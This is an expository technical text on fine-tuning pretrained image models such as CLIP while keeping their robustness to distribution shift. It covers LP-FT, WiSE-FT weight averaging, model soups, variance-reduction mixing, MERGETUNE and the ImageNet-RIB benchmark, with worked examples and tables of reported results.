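The size of the distortion depends on how the head is initialized. A head that begins far from a good solution produces large errors, which change both layers. If the head already fits the training data, the errors are near zero and the features hardly move, which is the reasoning behind LP-FT.

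### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ and the network computes a single feature, $B_1x_1+B_2x_2$. Pretraining has set $B_1=B_2\approx0.71$, which is the ideal direction. In the training inputs, $x_1$ varies and $x_2$ is always 0. The head $v$ starts at 0.

Linear probing has to make the weight on $x_1$ equal to 1, so $0.71v=1$ and $v\approx1.41$. The weight on $x_2$ is then also $1.41\times0.71=1$, although $x_2$ never varied in the probe's training data. This weight is correct because pretraining had already fixed the ratio between the two weights.

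Fine-tuning can reach a weight of 1 on $x_1$ by raising v, raising $B_1$ or both. With very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, the two changes are linked. From the gradients above, v² and $B_1^2$ always grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at its starting value:

$$v^2-B_1^2=0^2-0.71^2\approx-0.5$$

Training stops when $vB_1=1$. Substituting $B_1^2=v^2+0.5$ gives $v^2(v^2+0.5)=1$, so $v^2\approx0.78$, $v\approx0.88$ and $B_1\approx1.13$. $B_2$ is still 0.71, since no training input had an $x_2$ component.

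| | v | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.62 |
| LP-FT | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

All three trained models fit the training data perfectly. On the input (0, 1), where the correct output is 1, the fine-tuned model outputs 0.62. LP-FT changes nothing after probing because the error and both gradients are already zero.

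Stopping early would not help, because the weight on $x_2$, which is 0.71v, rises steadily from 0 and never exceeds 0.62. To get $x_2$ right, v would have to reach 1.41, but $B_1$ would then be about 1.58, and the weight on $x_1$ would be 2.24 instead of 1.

The example also shows why the quality of the pretrained features matters. Suppose pretraining had produced $B_1=0.5$ and $B_2\approx0.87$. Because probing keeps the pretrained features fixed, including any errors in them, it would need $v=2$, which makes the weight on $x_2$ about 1.73. Fine-tuning from zero would end with a weight of about 0.81, much closer to the correct value of 1.

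### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove that something similar happens with many inputs and features. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on a fine-tuned model's error on shifted data, which holds no matter when training stops. The bound is larger when the starting head is further from the ideal head, and smaller when the pretrained features are less accurate.

The theorem assumes a two-layer linear network, squared error and gradient flow. The training inputs must leave many directions of the input space uncovered, while the shifted inputs must vary in every direction. The pretrained features must also respond enough to the uncovered directions, because otherwise there would be nothing to distort. The features must be close to an ideal set that works for both kinds of data. If they are too far from it, the bound drops below zero and is uninformative.

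The proof follows the same logic as the example. The model can be accurate in the uncovered directions, where the features are unchanged, only if its head gets close to the ideal one. But moving the head that far also changes the features of the training data, and the model is then wrong on that data.

A second theorem shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning. On reference data, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct small flaws in the features that a probe cannot.

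The result for LP-FT is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues prove that it keeps the error on shifted data at zero if the pretrained features are perfect, because the probe is then already perfect and the second stage does nothing, as in the example. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice, so the argument for LP-FT rests mostly on experiments.

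### Checks on real networks

If fine-tuning simply overfits the reference data, stopping it at the right time should remove its disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues therefore chose the settings for both methods, including when to stop fine-tuning, by accuracy on the shifted data. Someone building a real classifier usually couldn't do this. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing. Fine-tuning did better on FMoW, with 40.2% against 37.1%, so the prediction that no stopping time helps held on average but not on every dataset.

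They also measured how far each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference has the predicted sign but is only about 12%, whereas in the idealised case the features of shifted inputs outside the training directions would not move at all. On FMoW, the features of shifted images moved more than those of reference images. LP-FT moved the features far less on every dataset, by a factor of nearly 20 on Living-17. This more clearly supports the claim that the starting head controls how much the features change.

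Two further experiments tested the conditions of the theory, and both results agree with it. With an older MoCo model whose features were worse, fine-tuning beat probing on Living-17's shifted images by 71% to 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, which hardly differs from the training distribution, fine-tuning beat probing by almost ten points.

If the problem is a badly initialised head, other ways of protecting the features should also help, and on Living-17 they did. Giving the head a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network raised accuracy on the shifted data from 77.7% to 80.4%. A regulariser that penalised moving the encoder's weights away from their pretrained values raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

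The results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Living-17 were a little less favourable to LP-FT. Probing scored 87.6% on the shifted images, LP-FT 86.1% and full fine-tuning 81.5%. LP-FT recovered three quarters of the accuracy that full fine-tuning had lost, but probing alone was still the best option for the shifted images.

### Fine-tuning CLIP from its zero-shot head

Most people who fine-tune CLIP start from the zero-shot head, which already classifies well, rather than from a random one. In the two-dimensional example, a head that starts at 1.3 instead of 0 ends with a weight of about 0.94 on $x_2$, close to the correct 1. The theory therefore gives much less reason to expect damage when the starting head is good. It doesn't rule damage out, because the error can be large even when its lower bound is small.

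In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) tested the theory by fine-tuning three CLIP Vision Transformers on ImageNet and on DomainNet's photographs. They measured feature movement as Kumar and colleagues did. On ImageNet, feature movement did not differ significantly between reference and shifted images. On DomainNet, the features of the shifted images moved more, the opposite of the prediction.

Nam and colleagues suggest the theory's assumptions don't fit real networks. A Vision Transformer is nonlinear, and shifted images are not at right angles to the training images. A sketch of a dog shares many features with a photograph of one, so training on photographs also changes how the encoder processes sketches.

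However, average distance is a crude measure of distortion. If training doubled every feature and halved the head's weights, all the features would move but no prediction would change. The head needs to fit the features of shifted images, and distance alone doesn't show whether it still does. The measurements by Nam and colleagues contradict the pattern that Kumar and colleagues had offered as evidence, but they don't prove that the head still fits those features.

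Their accuracy figures are a more serious problem for LP-FT. Both groups trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The table compares their results, with accuracy under shift averaged over those four datasets.

| Method | Kumar and colleagues: ImageNet | Kumar and colleagues: shifts | Nam and colleagues: ImageNet | Nam and colleagues: shifts |
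|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | – | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 58.1% | 78.6% | 54.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, untrained head | 81.7% | 48.1% | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| LP-FT | 81.7% | 60.6% | 82.1% | 53.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, zero-shot head | – | – | 82.8% | 57.1% |

In the experiments by Nam and colleagues, LP-FT gave ViT-B/16 the lowest accuracy under distribution shift of any method in the table, and full fine-tuning from a zero-initialized head beat the linear probe. The ranking was the same for the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. On DomainNet, ViT-B/16 scored 46.0% with LP-FT, 47.5% with a linear probe and 53.0% with full fine-tuning from a zero-initialized head. ImageNet-A was the only shift on which the linear probe beat full fine-tuning for all three models.

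The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates for full fine-tuning that were ten times higher than those for the second stage of LP-FT. They report that this choice did not affect the comparison much. But Nam and colleagues found that higher learning rates lowered CLIP's accuracy under shift, and they used the same low rate for all three starting heads. Some of LP-FT's advantage on the ImageNet shifts could therefore come from its lower learning rates. The learning rate can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two groups' linear probes also differ by almost four points.

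LP-FT's poor results also make sense given how CLIP's linear probe performed. In the theory, a head that fits the training data on perfect features is also correct on all other data. But Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's linear-probed head was less accurate than its zero-shot head on most of the ImageNet shifts. LP-FT keeps the features close to their original state but starts from a head that has already lost some robustness.

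Starting from the zero-shot head avoids that problem and gave the best average accuracy on the shifts for all three models Nam and colleagues fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models were still less accurate on the shifts than the zero-shot ones, by 2.2 points for the ViT-B/16. A bad starting head can't have caused this loss. Nam and colleagues attribute it to a weaker connection between the image encoder and the text encoder, and based a training objective on that idea.

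### A study with the opposite ranking

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* that linear probing was the least robust method and full fine-tuning the most robust. They trained on one of DomainNet's six styles at a time and tested on the other five. Linear probing scored 61% (±5) on the unseen styles, compared with 73% (±2) for full fine-tuning.

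Their base model was a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, rather than CLIP. Kumar and colleagues had already written that pretraining on ImageNet alone doesn't give good features for DomainNet, so they did not necessarily expect probing to win there. ImageNet-21k is larger than the ImageNet they had in mind, but it is still a poor preparation for quick doodles compared with CLIP's web images. Unlike a probe, full fine-tuning can add features that the encoder lacks.

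The two studies also measure performance differently. Li and colleagues report each method's highest score on unseen styles at any point during training, so a later decline would not count against it. In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on reference data. Neither comparison adjusts for reference accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also ran a test that chose the stopping point on shifted data, which is closer to Li and colleagues' measure, and probing still did better on average. The difference in pretraining is therefore the more likely reason for the reversed ranking, although no experiment has varied the pretraining while keeping the rest of Li and colleagues' set-up fixed.

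Models trained on photographs scored 64% on the other styles, and models trained on doodles scored 72%. This gap may come from the test images rather than from doodles teaching more general features. The models trained on photographs were tested on doodles, while the models trained on doodles were tested on photographs instead, which are probably much easier for a network pretrained mostly on photographs.

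Li and colleagues also tested five methods that train few parameters, including LoRA, adapters and BitFit, which changes only the constant terms that each layer adds. Apart from linear probing, all the methods scored similarly on the unseen styles. For this base model, small changes inside the encoder seem enough to get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. During training, accuracy on the unseen styles rose, levelled off, and then declined slightly at the end. This is compatible with the peak Andreassen and colleagues observed, because that peak was in effective robustness, not in shifted accuracy itself.

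## Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models

CLIP lost accuracy on the shifted images even when fine-tuning started from the zero-shot head. Wortsman and colleagues kept the training unchanged and addressed this loss afterwards with WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the original.

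Write $\theta_0$ for all the weights of the zero-shot classifier, meaning its image encoder and zero-shot head, and $\theta_1$ for the same weights after fine-tuning. The new model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after it, α = 0.5 makes it 0.23. The averaged model is as fast as either of the two, and trying another α takes no further training. The method does need an original model that can already do the task, which CLIP's zero-shot head provides.

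### Results on ImageNet and its shifts

The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px. The ObjectNet scores are for heads built from ImageNet's class names.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
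| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The effect of fine-tuning varies widely across the five test sets. It raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points and lowers it on ImageNet-A by 12.3, so the mean loss of 4.8 points describes none of the five well. Fine-tuning is the better choice for classifying photographs much like ImageNet's, but the original model is better for drawings.

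WiSE-FT makes that choice unnecessary here, because the averaged model is more accurate than both the original and fine-tuned models on every test set. Picking one of those two models at random for each image would give 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts, the midpoints between the two models. Averaging the weights gives over five points more on both.

At α = 0.4, the averaged model scores 86.2% on ImageNet, the same as the fine-tuned model, and 77.3% on the distribution shifts, so averaging adds 8.7 points of effective robustness.

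### How much of the fine-tuned model to use

The best α depends on which accuracy matters most. For this model, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% with α between 0.6 and 0.7, while mean accuracy over the five shifts peaks at 77.4% with α = 0.35. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will see. They also tried averaging on other models, including ALIGN and BASIC-L, which learned from image-text pairs as CLIP did, and a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then mean accuracy over the five shifts.

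| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.1% | 81.3% / 53.8% | 81.7% / 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |

The default α works less well outside CLIP. ALIGN and the ViT-H/14 lose about two points on ImageNet, and BASIC-L does slightly worse on the shifts than before fine-tuning. Each model had a better α (BASIC-L scores 86.9% and 85.0% at α = 0.1, for example), but finding it requires labelled images from the shifted distribution, which most users don't have.

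Averaging can help even when the original model does poorly on the task. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, zero-shot CLIP is right only 23.8% of the time in the worst region, and the fine-tuned model is right 46.0% of the time. Averaging their weights gives 49.5% and lowers accuracy on the reference images by only 0.3 points. WiSE-FT also raised reference accuracy on six smaller datasets.

### Learning rates that look the same on ImageNet

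The learning rate controls the size of each training update. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points under distribution shift.

People normally choose training settings by accuracy on held-out reference images, but that accuracy is often barely different between robust and fragile fine-tuned models, and it can even be higher for the fragile ones. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points and lowered it on the distribution shifts by 8.

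This is consistent with the finding that ImageNet accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, because that finding concerned networks trained only on ImageNet, which have little robustness to lose. Fine-tuned versions of one CLIP model start with a lot of robustness and lose different amounts, so their ImageNet and shifted accuracies don't lie on a single line.

WiSE-FT makes the choice of learning rate matter less. Wortsman and colleagues took a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵, which was not robust, and varied α. The results were at least as good as any they got by changing the learning rate, training for fewer epochs or stopping early. Penalising the squared distance from the original weights, $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, did worse than WiSE-FT.

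Only other forms of weight averaging did as well. One of these keeps a running average μ of the weights during training. It starts at $\theta_0$ and moves a small fraction 1 − δ of the way towards the current weights at each step. After T steps,

$$\mu_T=\delta^{T}\theta_0+(1-\delta^{T})\,\bar\theta$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a weighted mean of the models along the way. This is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − δᵀ, applied to $\bar\theta$ instead of the final model. With δ = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, α would be about 0.63. People who use running averages for other reasons may therefore already be keeping some of the original model without intending to.

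### Why averaging works for a linear head

If fine-tuning changes only the head, both models use the same features $g(x)$, and averaging their heads is the same as averaging their class scores:

$$g(x)^{\top}\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big]=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)^{\top}W_0+\alpha\,g(x)^{\top}W_1$$

Averaged scores help if each model is more confident where it is more often right. Suppose there are two classes, lemon and orange, and the models give these invented scores:

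| Image | Zero-shot (lemon, orange) | Fine-tuned (lemon, orange) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a lemon | (4.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 2.6) | (3.0, 1.8) |
| Photograph of an orange | (2.2, 2.0) | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.6, 3.0) |

The averaged model classifies both images correctly, although the zero-shot and fine-tuned models each misclassify one. Averaging requires no information about which image is shifted. On the sketch, the zero-shot model scores lemon 3.0 higher than orange, while the fine-tuned model scores orange only 0.6 higher than lemon, so the average still scores lemon higher. On the photograph, the fine-tuned model has the larger margin, so the average gives the same label as the fine-tuned model. The sketch stays correctly classified for any α below 0.83, where $3.0(1-\alpha)$ equals $0.6\alpha$.

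CLIP's scores show this pattern. Wortsman and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores and found that it was larger for the fine-tuned linear classifier on ImageNet and larger for the zero-shot classifier under distribution shift. When the two classifiers gave different predictions, the average matched the zero-shot classifier more often on every shift except ImageNetV2, the shift that most resembles ImageNet.

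The argument depends on the two sets of scores having comparable scales. Multiplying all the fine-tuned scores by six would not change that model's answers, but the average for the sketch would become (8.0, 8.3), which gives the wrong answer. For ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the zero-shot scores on ImageNet's training images before averaging.

Averaging scores can also help a network trained independently of CLIP. An EfficientNet-B6 reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifts. Averaging its scores equally with those of zero-shot CLIP gave 86.2% and 75.9%, higher on the shifts than CLIP alone. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from models making different mistakes. However, both networks have to run on every image.

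### Averaging every layer

Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the simple argument no longer holds. In a network with several layers, weights multiply one another, so averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one. For example, a network that computes $f(x)=abx$ outputs x when a = b = 1 and also when a = b = −1. Averaging these weights gives a = b = 0, which makes the output zero for every x.

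Averaging can fail just as badly with large networks. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes an earlier experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random weights but with the images in a different order. The average of such a pair did no better than guessing on ImageNet. Averaging did not reduce accuracy, however, if the two networks had shared the first part of their training.

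Linear mode connectivity is the name for this second case: two trained models have similar accuracy, and it stays about as high along the whole straight line between their weights. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version can differ in accuracy, so Wortsman and colleagues tested a version that allows for this:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

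It held for every α they tried, on ImageNet and all five shifts. For some α, the averaged model was also better than both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. Over a short distance, a network's scores change almost in proportion to its weights:

$$f(\theta)\approx f(\theta_0)+\nabla f(\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

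If this were exact, substituting $\theta_\alpha$ would give $(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1)$. Averaging the weights would then again be the same as averaging the scores, and the lemon example would apply to the whole network.

It isn't exact, and Wortsman and colleagues later worked out approximately what the difference depends on. For any two models, with $L$ the classification loss,

$$L_{\text{weights}}-L_{\text{scores}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2}+s^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_{Y}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right)$$

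Here s is a scale factor for the scores, $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class Y, and Y is drawn from the averaged model's predictions. If the loss curves upwards along the line between the models, the first term is negative and favours averaging the weights. The second term always favours averaging the scores, but it is small when the two models nearly agree or the averaged model is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well except for models trained at a high learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which had moved far from their starting point.

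The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped along the path from the original model to the fine-tuned one, but doesn't explain why. It is even more surprising that models along this path also do well on sketches, since fine-tuning used photographs and didn't take the error on sketches into account. Wortsman and colleagues describe both the exact shape of the loss and the connection between errors on the two kinds of images as open problems.

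### Model soups

WiSE-FT needs a fine-tuned model, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing one. Instead of using only one, a model soup averages the weights of several models that were fine-tuned separately from the same starting point.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. A "uniform soup" averages the weights of all 72 models. To make a "greedy soup", they ranked the models by accuracy on a held-out 2% or so of the training images. Starting with the best model, they went down the list and added each one to the average only if it did not lower the held-out accuracy. The greedy soup ended up with five models.

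| | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Average of all 72 models' scores | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The first two rows show the selection problem again, since the two best models differ by only half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifts. Both soups beat either model on the shifts. The greedy soup also matches the accuracy obtained there by averaging all the models' scores, which requires running 72 networks on each image. A soup can fail when some of its models were trained at a high learning rate, because accuracy may then drop along the line between their weights. The greedy procedure tends to leave such models out.

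Averaging two models helped more when they had moved from the starting point in more different directions. Some of this benefit may be the same as WiSE-FT's, because a soup also moves the weights back towards the base model. If five models have all moved the same distance from the starting point in perpendicular directions, their average is only 45% as far from it ($1/\sqrt5$). The weights move back less if the directions overlap.

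The gains shrink when the individual models already perform well. With 58 versions of ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on JFT images, the greedy soup scored 90.9% on ImageNet and 85.0% on the shifts, compared with 90.7% and 84.4% for the single model with the best held-out accuracy.

Whether soups bring more substantial improvements than WiSE-FT, as Wortsman and colleagues say, depends on the comparison. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reports 77.9% on ImageNet and 50.5% on the shifts for WiSE-FT with the same ViT-B/32. The greedy soup is about 3 points better on ImageNet and 0.3 points better on the shifts. But the best single model in the soup experiments had 80.4% on ImageNet, while the fine-tuned model that Zhu and colleagues started from had 76.2%. From those starting points, WiSE-FT gained 1.7 points on ImageNet and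 6.3 on the shifts, while the soup gained 0.7 and 2.9. Most of the soup's lead therefore comes from better fine-tuning. The two methods can also be combined by using a soup as $\theta_1$ in WiSE-FT.

### A different mixture for each image

A fixed α applies the same mixture of the two models to every image, although the fine-tuned model is probably better on a photograph of a newt and the original on a tattoo of a dog. Zhu and colleagues therefore set the mixture separately for each image, in a method called variance reduction fine-tuning.

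They first go through the training images and collect those that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. For a new image x, they compute the distance d(x) between its features and nearby images in this collection. (They use the k-th nearest one, where k is 0.1% of the collection, so that one mislabelled image can't decide the result.) A small distance suggests that the zero-shot model will fail on x too. The fine-tuned model then gets the weight

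$$\omega(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}$$

and the zero-shot model gets the rest. The method averages the two models' predicted probabilities, not their parameters.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, values that Zhu and colleagues use as an illustration, the fine-tuned model has a weight of 0.84 for an image at distance 0.5 and still has 0.46 for the most distant ImageNet test images, at about 1.6. The method therefore always uses both models and changes only their proportions. Using a detector for shifted images to choose a single model for each image worked worse, with at most 58.4% on the shifts compared with 61.8% for the mixture. In a sample of test images, the nearest were mostly fine-grained animal species and the most distant were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

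The name comes from the method's justification. If the two models' errors are independent and have variances $V_0$ and $V_1$ on an image, the error of the mixture has variance

$$(1-\omega)^2V_0+\omega^2V_1$$

which is smallest when $\omega=V_0/(V_0+V_1)$. With $V_0=4$ and $V_1=1$, the best ω is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8, compared with 1.25 for an equal mixture. Two models that share a base model will probably share some errors as well, so this is a reason to vary the mixture more than a proof of the particular formula.

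Zhu and colleagues report that their method gains 1.5 to 2.0 points on the ImageNet shifts over averaging the two models' outputs with a fixed weight. In their results, it scores 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than WiSE-FT on the shifts and 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on ImageNet. It also has to run both models, which doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

Even this smaller gain depends on the choice of α. Zhu and colleagues chose it by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, which favours a high α. For a ViT-B/16, their WiSE-FT model scored 82.5% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the shifts, while variance reduction scored 82.3% and 61.8%. But in the original WiSE-FT experiments, with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 of almost identical accuracy, α = 0.6 gave 82.4% and 61.9%. The per-image mixture did no better than WiSE-FT with a well-chosen constant. Its advantage is that one can reach that result without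 knowing the right constant, since Zhu and colleagues used no shifted images to tune it.

### Continued training with MERGETUNE

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MERGETUNE* that the original and fine-tuned models can be too far apart for the weights on a straight line between them to work well. They continue training after fine-tuning to find a third set of weights, w, such that the weights on a straight line from w to either model work well.

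The path from w to the fine-tuned model $\theta_1$ should have a low loss on the fine-tuning data, which is easy to measure. The path to the original model $\theta_0$ should have a low loss on CLIP's pretraining data, which is private. Wang and colleagues replace this second loss with an approximation. Pretraining ended near a minimum, so the slope of the loss at $\theta_0$ should be about zero, and nearby the loss should grow with the square of the distance. If it also grows equally fast in every direction, keeping it low just means staying close to $\theta_0$. The full training objective becomes

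$$L(w)=L_{\text{ft}}(w)+\lambda\|w-\theta_0\|^2+c\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L_{\text{ft}}\big(\theta_1+t(w-\theta_1)\big)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data, λ and c set the strength of the last two terms, and t runs from 0 to 1. In practice, training evaluates the last term at five or ten values of t.

The assumption of equal growth in every direction is convenient but probably false, because changing some weights surely damages a model more than changing others. The middle term is also the distance penalty that fell short of WiSE-FT when used alone during fine-tuning. Anything new must therefore come from the last term or the starting point. In tests with learned prompts, MERGETUNE worked best when it started from a mixture containing 30% to 60% of the fine-tuned model, which is already a weight average.

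The table compares the methods on a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16. The two rows with a fixed α are from the original WiSE-FT experiments.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| WiSE-FT, α chosen on ImageNet | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.6 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| Variance reduction | 82.3% | 61.8% |
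| MERGETUNE | 82.3% | 62.3% |
| MERGETUNE, then averaged with the original | 82.2% | 62.9% |

Wang and colleagues compare their method, MERGETUNE, with the WiSE-FT model in the second row. MERGETUNE gains 1.7 points over that model on the shifts and loses about 0.3 on ImageNet. Averaging MERGETUNE's weights with the original model's afterwards raises the gain on the shifts to 2.3 points. Against WiSE-FT at α = 0.6, MERGETUNE gains only 0.4 points on the shifts, or 1.0 with the extra averaging, and loses 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet. WiSE-FT's default of α = 0.5 does as well on the shifts as anything in the table, but about half a point worse on ImageNet.

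These results also count against the idea that a gap between the models limits WiSE-FT. In the original experiments, every model interpolated between CLIP and its fully fine-tuned version was more accurate than the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. MERGETUNE beats zero-shot CLIP on all five shifts after full fine-tuning, but so did WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 in 2021.

MERGETUNE has a clearer advantage for linear probes. Starting from a ViT-B/16 probe with 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 57.4% on the shifts, it reached 80.0% and 59.7%, or 79.9% and 60.2% after averaging with the original model. WiSE-FT with a similar probe scored 58.3% on the shifts when it had 80.0% on ImageNet, and at most 58.8% when it had 79.9%. MERGETUNE therefore gains about 1.4 points on the shifts over WiSE-FT at the same ImageNet accuracy. The encoder stays frozen, so this gain must come from better class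 vectors.

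## Fine-tuning on small datasets and the models that lose the most

Full fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million images usually lowered CLIP's accuracy on the shifted test sets by a few points. The loss can be far larger with only a few thousand labelled images, which is all many people have. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that models pretrained on web data lost more than 30 points, while similar networks pretrained on ImageNet lost little or nothing. Most of the loss disappeared with a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

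### How the benchmark works

In ImageNet-RIB, Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a model on one shifted ImageNet test set, such as ImageNet-R, and evaluate it on the others. They repeat this for each test set, starting from the original model each time.

Suppose there are n datasets. Write $A_0^{(j)}$ for the original model's accuracy on dataset j, and $A_i^{(j)}$ for its accuracy on j after fine-tuning on dataset i. The score for fine-tuning on i is the average change on the other datasets, and mRI is the mean of these scores:

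$$\mathrm{RI}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_0^{(j)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{mRI}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RI}_i$$

For example, a model might score 50%, 60% and 40% on three datasets before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the first, it scores 54% on the second and 36% on the third. These are changes of −6 and −4 points, so $\mathrm{RI}_1$ is their average, −5. If $\mathrm{RI}_2$ and $\mathrm{RI}_3$ are −2 and −4, mRI is about −3.7.

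The mRI averages relative robustness and leaves out accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning. A model that became excellent at classifying sketches could therefore have the same mRI as one that fine-tuning left inaccurate even on sketches.

### Losses after pretraining on web data

The table gives mRI for four ViT-B/16 models after full fine-tuning. AugReg is a training recipe with strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and regularisation. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet.

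| Pretraining data | mRI (points) |
|---|---|
| LAION-2B | −38.1 |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | −38.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | −5.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | +1.3 |

These web-trained models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so they were not zero-shot classifiers, and the benchmark measured the effect of a second round of fine-tuning. The first round might have made them fragile.

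Hwang and colleagues also tested CLIP models with zero-shot heads, and these lost about as much, so the first round of fine-tuning can't be the main cause of the losses. Average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 16.1% for a model pretrained on LAION-2B, and from 50.2% to 19.0% for one pretrained on LAION-400M. The LAION-2B model lost more, going from 3.3 points ahead of the other model to 2.9 points behind.

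A small drop in accuracy is not always a good sign, because a model that starts with low accuracy can't drop far. The comparison is less ambiguous here because the web-trained models in the table also ended up less accurate than the ImageNet-trained ones.

The table is weak evidence that more pretraining data makes a model more fragile. Of the two LAION models, the one with more pretraining data lost more, but OpenAI's model lost as much as the LAION-2B model after pretraining on about a fifth as many pairs. The training methods also differ, since the web-trained models learned from captions with a contrastive loss and the other two learned from labels with AugReg.

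### The optimiser

Hwang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001. This time the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. CLIP models with zero-shot heads lost only 0.9 to 2.6 points. The two web-trained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet were still the least robust.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual alternative, changes a weight w in proportion to its gradient g:

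$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,g$$

where η is the learning rate. AdamW first divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Apart from a small extra term that shrinks the weights, its update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here m is a running average of g, v is a running average of g², and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

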